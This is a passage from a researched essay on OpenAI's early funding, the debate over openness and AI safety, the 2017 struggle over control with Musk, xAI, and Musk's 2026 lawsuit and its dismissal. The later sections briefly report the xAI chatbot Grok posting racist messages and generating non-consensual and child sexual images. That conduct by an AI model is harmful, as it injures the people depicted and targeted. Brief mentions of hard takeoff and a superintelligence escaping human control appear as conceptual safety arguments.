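Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment. On 22 November 2015 he told Brockman that they needed to go much higher than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

The launch announcement named nine backers, including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing business, and said that together they had committed $1 billion. It added that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) described the whole $1 billion as Musk's commitment. That misstates the announcement, although Musk had privately promised close to that amount.

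Far less money arrived. OpenAI said in March 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (OpenAI, 2024). Musk testified in 2026 that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms". Altman told the same court that Musk had provided 28% of the nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020 (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). If $38 million was 28%, the total was about $136 million, close to the $133.2 million in donations through 2021 that TechStory reported from tax filings.

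The nonprofit received roughly 13% of the announced $1 billion as donations, and Musk's gifts came to just under 4% of the $1 billion. Microsoft also offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million in September 2016, but counting that discount as a gift would still leave the total below a fifth of the announced amount.

Musk's promise to cover the shortfall looks worse. If the other donors gave about $98 million, he had offered to provide the remaining $900 million or so, and he paid about 4% of that. In his defence, the announcement set no deadline and said that OpenAI wouldn't need most of the money for years. By the time it did, he had fallen out with his co-founders over control of OpenAI. But he had chosen the number for the impression it would make, and researchers who gave up large salaries that winter were entitled to take it seriously.

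Estimates of Musk's contribution have ranged from $15 million to $100 million. He claimed the higher figure on X in 2023, then told CNBC it was "on the order of $50 million". The Tribune reported that the news site TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million to him in official filings. According to the judge's account in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, on FindLaw, Musk gave some of the money through Y Combinator's charity and some through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at other charities that pass on a donor's money. The paperwork for such gifts needn't identify the donor, which may explain why TechCrunch found so little.

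The judge put the total at about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. The remaining $25 million or so came in quarterly payments of $5 million, or about five payments. Ortutay dates the whole $38 million to between December 2015 and May 2017. Those dates fit the quarterly payments well but can't be right for the rent, which continued after May 2017.

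The drop from about $45 million remains unexplained. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk's lawyer used that figure, and *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (Varona, 2025) reported that a March 2025 ruling referred to "over $44 million". None of these sources says what happened to the other $6 million or $7 million.

According to the judge's figures, Musk had probably given OpenAI between $20 million and $30 million by the time Vanity Fair published its profile of his "Billion-Dollar Crusade". By 2020 he had given OpenAI almost four times what he had pledged to FLI for safety research. Most of the money he spent on addressing the danger of AI went to a laboratory that was trying to build AI, though OpenAI also did safety research.

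### Does spreading AI make it safer?

OpenAI's founders thought AI would be safer if many people had it. In his draft of the launch announcement, Musk wrote that the company's philosophy was to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible". In March 2016, Brockman explained the reasoning in answers he prepared for a Wired fact checker. He wrote that many AI agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check.

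This is the old idea of a balance of power, and it is somewhat persuasive as long as AI systems obey their owners. Open publication also lets outsiders find mistakes.

On 2 January 2016, someone wrote to Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket and to criticise this plan. The released copy omits the sender's name, but it was apparently Hassabis. He had noticed Musk and others from OpenAI "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI" in interviews, and told Musk that openness was no "panacea" for the safety problem. He wrote that there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay the blogger Scott Alexander had published six days after OpenAI's launch, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

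If the sender was Hassabis, he had an obvious interest in discouraging a rival that was hiring away researchers. But his criticism didn't serve that interest especially well, because DeepMind would have been among those to benefit most from anything OpenAI gave away.

Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Within the hour, Sutskever replied with a fair summary of Alexander's worry. In a "hard takeoff", AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. If that happens, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, someone unscrupulous with enough computer hardware could use everything OpenAI had published, skip the safety work and finish first. Brockman's balance of power would then fail, because nobody else would have a system of similar ability or the time to build one.

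The argument depends on both assumptions. With a slow takeoff, other developers could catch up and restrain the reckless one. If safe AI were as easy to build as unsafe AI, recklessness would bring no advantage. Sutskever didn't dispute either assumption in his reply. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI neared its goal. He explained that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

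Sutskever's answer is sensible for the weak systems of 2016, but it gives up OpenAI's founding idea when it was supposed to matter most. If OpenAI stops sharing as it approaches AGI, there will be no crowd of equally capable AIs to restrain a bad one, and the outcome would depend on whether OpenAI is careful and generous. The founders were unwilling to trust Google with that position, and they give no reason in the exchange why the world should trust them with it.

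It also assumes that OpenAI would know when to stop sharing. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that within as little as four years each overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". A laboratory that might get AGI overnight can't count on having time to become more secretive gradually, so it would have to stop publishing well before it was sure of the danger.

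Publishing research doesn't distribute power evenly, because readers need hardware to use it. In the same email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000 graphics chips, the processors researchers use to train neural networks. OpenAI had 600. Google, which Musk had founded OpenAI to oppose, was therefore best placed to exploit OpenAI's published work.

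OpenAI committed to more openness in public than in private, though the two positions weren't flatly contradictory. In its founding documents, OpenAI said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit", which left room for exceptions. In answers for Wired that Musk approved, Brockman allowed that it "might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". A careful reader could have learned from these statements that OpenAI might one day keep its research secret.

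The same reader wouldn't have learned how practical the reasons for openness were. Sutskever wrote in his email that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Brockman told Wired that giving research away would most benefit the world. Both reasons may have been true, but only the second was suitable to give publicly. In April 2016, four months after his "Yup", Musk sent his aide Sam Teller his reply to Dowd's question. In it he said he had created OpenAI to distribute AI's power widely, but he didn't mention that its openness was temporary.

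Musk later treated openness as a binding promise. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes the judge's summary of his claim that his gifts came with two fundamental terms, "that OpenAI be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit". His "Yup" is strong evidence against an unconditional version of the first term. It's weaker evidence that he would have accepted secrecy for commercial reasons, since Sutskever had justified secrecy only as a precaution against dangerous AI. Musk acknowledged in court that no contract contained either term, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He testified that "if you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit", and said he had relied on OpenAI's mission and its corporate charter.

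## What Musk and OpenAI did after the profile, 2017 to 2026

Less than three months after Vanity Fair published its profile, OpenAI's researchers told Musk that they needed far more computing power. The question of how to pay for it led to a fight over who would control OpenAI.

### Why the founders wanted billions

On 12 June 2017, Ilya Sutskever sent Musk the first of a series of fortnightly updates. He explained that a big cluster of computers used to let a laboratory run more experiments, but not bigger ones, so a university group could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors to run an experiment a hundred times larger than a single machine could, in about the same time. He thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become ten to a hundred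 times larger.

In July he told Musk that expanding from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially, though he believed AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". Ten billion dollars was more than seventy times what the nonprofit's donors gave between 2015 and 2020, and it was probably an underestimate. Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI kept raising more.

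Musk accepted the argument about computing. After a meeting on 13 July, Greg Brockman wrote to Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that Musk had called the nonprofit structure "def the right one early on" but said it might not be the right one now. Brockman had no lawsuit to prepare for at the time, so his note is good evidence of what Musk thought that summer.

Eight days later, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed a for-profit company from 2018, then a government project at an unspecified date. This was far from the founding plan to spread AI as broadly as possible, since OpenAI couldn't give its work to everyone if it had to keep it from China.

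On 11 August, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night, Musk told his co-founders that the win was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

### "Unilateral absolute control"

OpenAI released these emails in December 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. In an accompanying commentary, it said he had demanded majority ownership, "absolute control" and the post of chief executive. The messages support much of this. On 4 September 2017, Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60% of the new company. OpenAI also says Musk told his co-founders on a call that he didn't care about the shares personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. No document in the release confirms this. If he did say it, he meant to use profits from AI to pay for a city that he wanted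 partly as a refuge from AI.

The claim of "absolute control" is harder to judge. Late on 12 September, Musk proposed a board on which he could appoint four members, while Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 people, or to 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, Musk's four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

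Under Musk's rules, a new member could join only if all but one of the existing members agreed. Any two of his four appointees could therefore have blocked every newcomer, which would have let him keep four of the seven votes for as long as he liked. He had promised to give up control, but his share would have fallen to a quarter only if he still wanted it to.

Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, to become the new OpenAI. It was called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. On 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which told Musk that the plan gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he didn't want such control, but had shown in the negotiations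 that it was extremely important to him. As an example, they said he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, though he also told them he hated being one.

They wrote that they shared Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose. The argument applies even if Musk meant well, because a safeguard that works only while the person in charge has good intentions offers little protection. Musk had applied the same reasoning to Google.

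Sutskever and Brockman were nearly as hard on Altman in the email. They wrote that they couldn't fully trust his judgment because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". The researchers had also seen a danger in giving one person too much power. Altman still got the job eventually, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* noted.

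Musk answered nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He wrote that they could either do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

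This exchange supports Musk's later lawsuit better than anything he wrote in 2015. He told his co-founders plainly that he wouldn't pay for a start-up, and Altman reassured him. But Musk had spent the summer negotiating to own most of that start-up, and he objected to it only after his co-founders refused him control.

### Tesla, Musk's departure and the for-profit arm

According to OpenAI, after the talks failed Musk proposed merging the laboratory into Tesla, which would provide a budget of a billion dollars immediately and more later. His email of 31 January 2018 is less specific. He warned that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and named two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". Emails that OpenAI had released earlier, in March 2024, show more clearly what he favored. In early February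 2018 he forwarded and endorsed a suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and rely on it for money.

The researchers didn't want to work at Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected in September to buying a chip company through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to maximise shareholder returns, which was not OpenAI's mission. A merger would also have given Musk much of the control they had just refused him.

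Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff on 20 February 2018 and resigned as co-chair. The public explanation was a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. The conflict was real, since he told the staff he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, but the explanation omitted the fight over control. OpenAI says he also encouraged them to raise billions of dollars a year.

On 26 December 2018, Musk wrote that without a dramatic change, the probability of OpenAI being relevant compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He was right about the cost but badly underestimated OpenAI's ability to raise the money.

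In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, governed by the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns. Musk saw the announcement in advance and, according to OpenAI, asked only that it make explicit that he had no financial interest in the new company. He also turned down offers of shares. It is debatable whether he could fairly have expected another outcome. His January 2018 email had said that expanding OpenAI would require more "funds donated", and Brockman had replied that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit". But Brockman had also told him that investors were much keener than donors, and nobody had found a donor willing to give billions every year.

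### The pause letter and xAI

On 22 March 2023 FLI, which Musk had funded since 2015, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, eight days earlier. Musk signed the letter. According to OpenAI's timeline, he started xAI, his own for-profit AI company, the same month.

The pause would have suited xAI, because it would have held back OpenAI, which already had GPT-4, and barely affected a new company with no model. This is a good reason to distrust Musk as a spokesman for the letter, but it isn't an objection to the letter itself, since many other signatories were academics with no laboratory to promote. Musk could also say that he was willing to stop if everyone else did, and that competing was the second-best choice if they didn't. Nobody paused, and xAI released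 its chatbot, Grok, that November.

Musk's case for xAI resembles Altman's 2015 case for OpenAI, that someone trustworthy should build AI if it was coming anyway. Musk first used this reasoning against Google, when he helped create OpenAI, and later against OpenAI itself. Anyone who distrusts the existing laboratories can make the same argument, and each new laboratory gives the others more reason to hurry.

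Grok's behaviour hasn't made xAI look like the careful alternative. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* described the chatbot's tendency to post racist messages and to generate sexual images of adults without their consent and explicit images of children. These failures harm people and bear on whether a company can control what its product does, though they are very different from a superintelligence escaping human control. In 2016, Musk had cited a misbehaving Microsoft chatbot as a reason for caution.

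By the time of the trial in spring 2026, SpaceX had bought xAI and was preparing to go public. Public shareholders would then own part of Musk's AI laboratory and expect a return, which was the conflict Sutskever and Brockman had worried about with Tesla.

### Musk on the witness stand

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. His complaint was partly about charity and partly about competition. In one filing, quoted by ABC News, he accused OpenAI and Microsoft of using his donations to build "a for-profit monopoly, one now specifically targeting xAI". Altman said Musk sued because he was a competitor and OpenAI was doing well.

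Musk was the first witness when the trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. He said Altman "stole a charity" by creating a for-profit company that became "the main thing" at OpenAI. His lawyers argued that OpenAI had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" and moved its employees and intellectual property into the for-profit company. They said that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, the company abandoned openness and safety and enriched "investors and insiders". A restructuring in October 2025 had left the nonprofit with 26% of the for-profit company, slightly less than Microsoft's share.

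OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had supported a for-profit when he expected to run it, and was unhappy that OpenAI had done so well without him. They also argued that he gave his $38 million without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce.

Both accounts can be partly true. Musk lost a fight for control, as the 2017 emails show, and his objections to profit became much firmer afterwards. He had asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him, which is evidence against simple greed, although a large award would still have hurt a rival of his own company, xAI. But his motives don't determine whether Altman and Brockman misused a charity.

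Much of Musk's testimony was about the danger of AI. He said the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it out of the control of anyone out to make money, according to Axios. He also said those building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, but he didn't have to explain the contradiction because securities rules restrict what a company's leaders may say before a share sale.

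OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, and Musk replied that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe. When Savitt asked about its "safety card", Musk smiled and said, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" "Safety card" is an informal name for a system card, a document that sets out a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. Savitt's wording was loose, so Musk's question wasn't absurd, but xAI publishes similar documents and calls them "model cards". Musk's first answer is more damaging, because if seeking profit makes an AI company unsafe whatever precautions it takes, then xAI is unsafe too.

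Savitt also suggested that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist material. Musk said that reading such things doesn't make you racist or sexist. That is a fair point about training data, since developers can train a model not to repeat the worst of that data, but it is a poor defence of a chatbot that did post racist messages. Musk also testified that xAI had "partly" used distillation of OpenAI's systems to build Grok, meaning that it trained Grok on their outputs. He called this a general practice among AI companies.

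Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made clear early in the trial that she didn't want a debate about AI's dangers, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. When Musk's side asked what its expert witness, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, could discuss, she ruled out existential risk. Her ruling was reasonable in a case about a charity's money, but it meant nobody properly tested Musk's claims about extinction. Protesters outside the courthouse denounced both Musk and Altman.

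### The verdict and the appeal

The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May and decided unanimously in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she agreed and dismissed the case. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said, according to Michigan Public.

The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, as The Decoder (2026) reported. Musk lost because of those answers, and the jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Savitt nevertheless said that the finding confirmed the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and wrote, "The only question is WHEN they did it!"

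Musk called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf". He said her decision gave people a licence to loot charities if they could keep it quiet for a few years. But OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm publicly in 2019 and had shown Musk the announcement first. The jury's finding also implies that he had noticed the conduct he was complaining about more than three years before he sued. His better argument is that the real breach came with the 2023 Microsoft deal, which was well within the time limit, but the jurors evidently didn't see that deal as a new breach.

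OpenAI and Microsoft avoided a possible order to pay OpenAI's nonprofit. Michigan Public put the amount at up to $150 billion, and The Decoder put Musk's demand at $134 billion. Musk had also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the precedent would be "incredibly destructive to charitable giving in America", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he had filed that appeal by early December 2026. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit received notice in July of a different appeal against OpenAI, from xAI, over the dismissal of a trade-secrets suit. If Musk wins an appeal against the May verdict,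 he will probably still have to prove that OpenAI did something wrong, since no court has decided whether it did.

In another case, an antitrust suit in Texas, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026, and OpenAI asked the court to reveal the terms because they might undermine the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. A jury in Fort Worth will hear the case in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

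### Dowd's later writing

Dowd had returned to OpenAI's founders before the trial, in her 2023 column "OpenAI, Elon Musk (who's the good guy), and the coming apocalypse". Judging by Newser's summary, the column emphasised the founders' promises more than the profile had. By 2023 OpenAI had a for-profit arm and billions of dollars from Microsoft, so Dowd presumably meant it as criticism when she repeated Sutskever's 2016 assurance that the founders weren't out to enrich themselves.

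The best evidence for Dowd's suspicion became public only after her column. In the "Honest Thoughts" email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They wrote that they had neglected the question of who would control AGI because they thought their shares were good enough. Sutskever had given Dowd his assurance only the year before.

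Her 2025 collection, *Notorious*, is weaker evidence of how her opinion of Musk had changed, because it includes a portrait she wrote before he entered Trump's circle.
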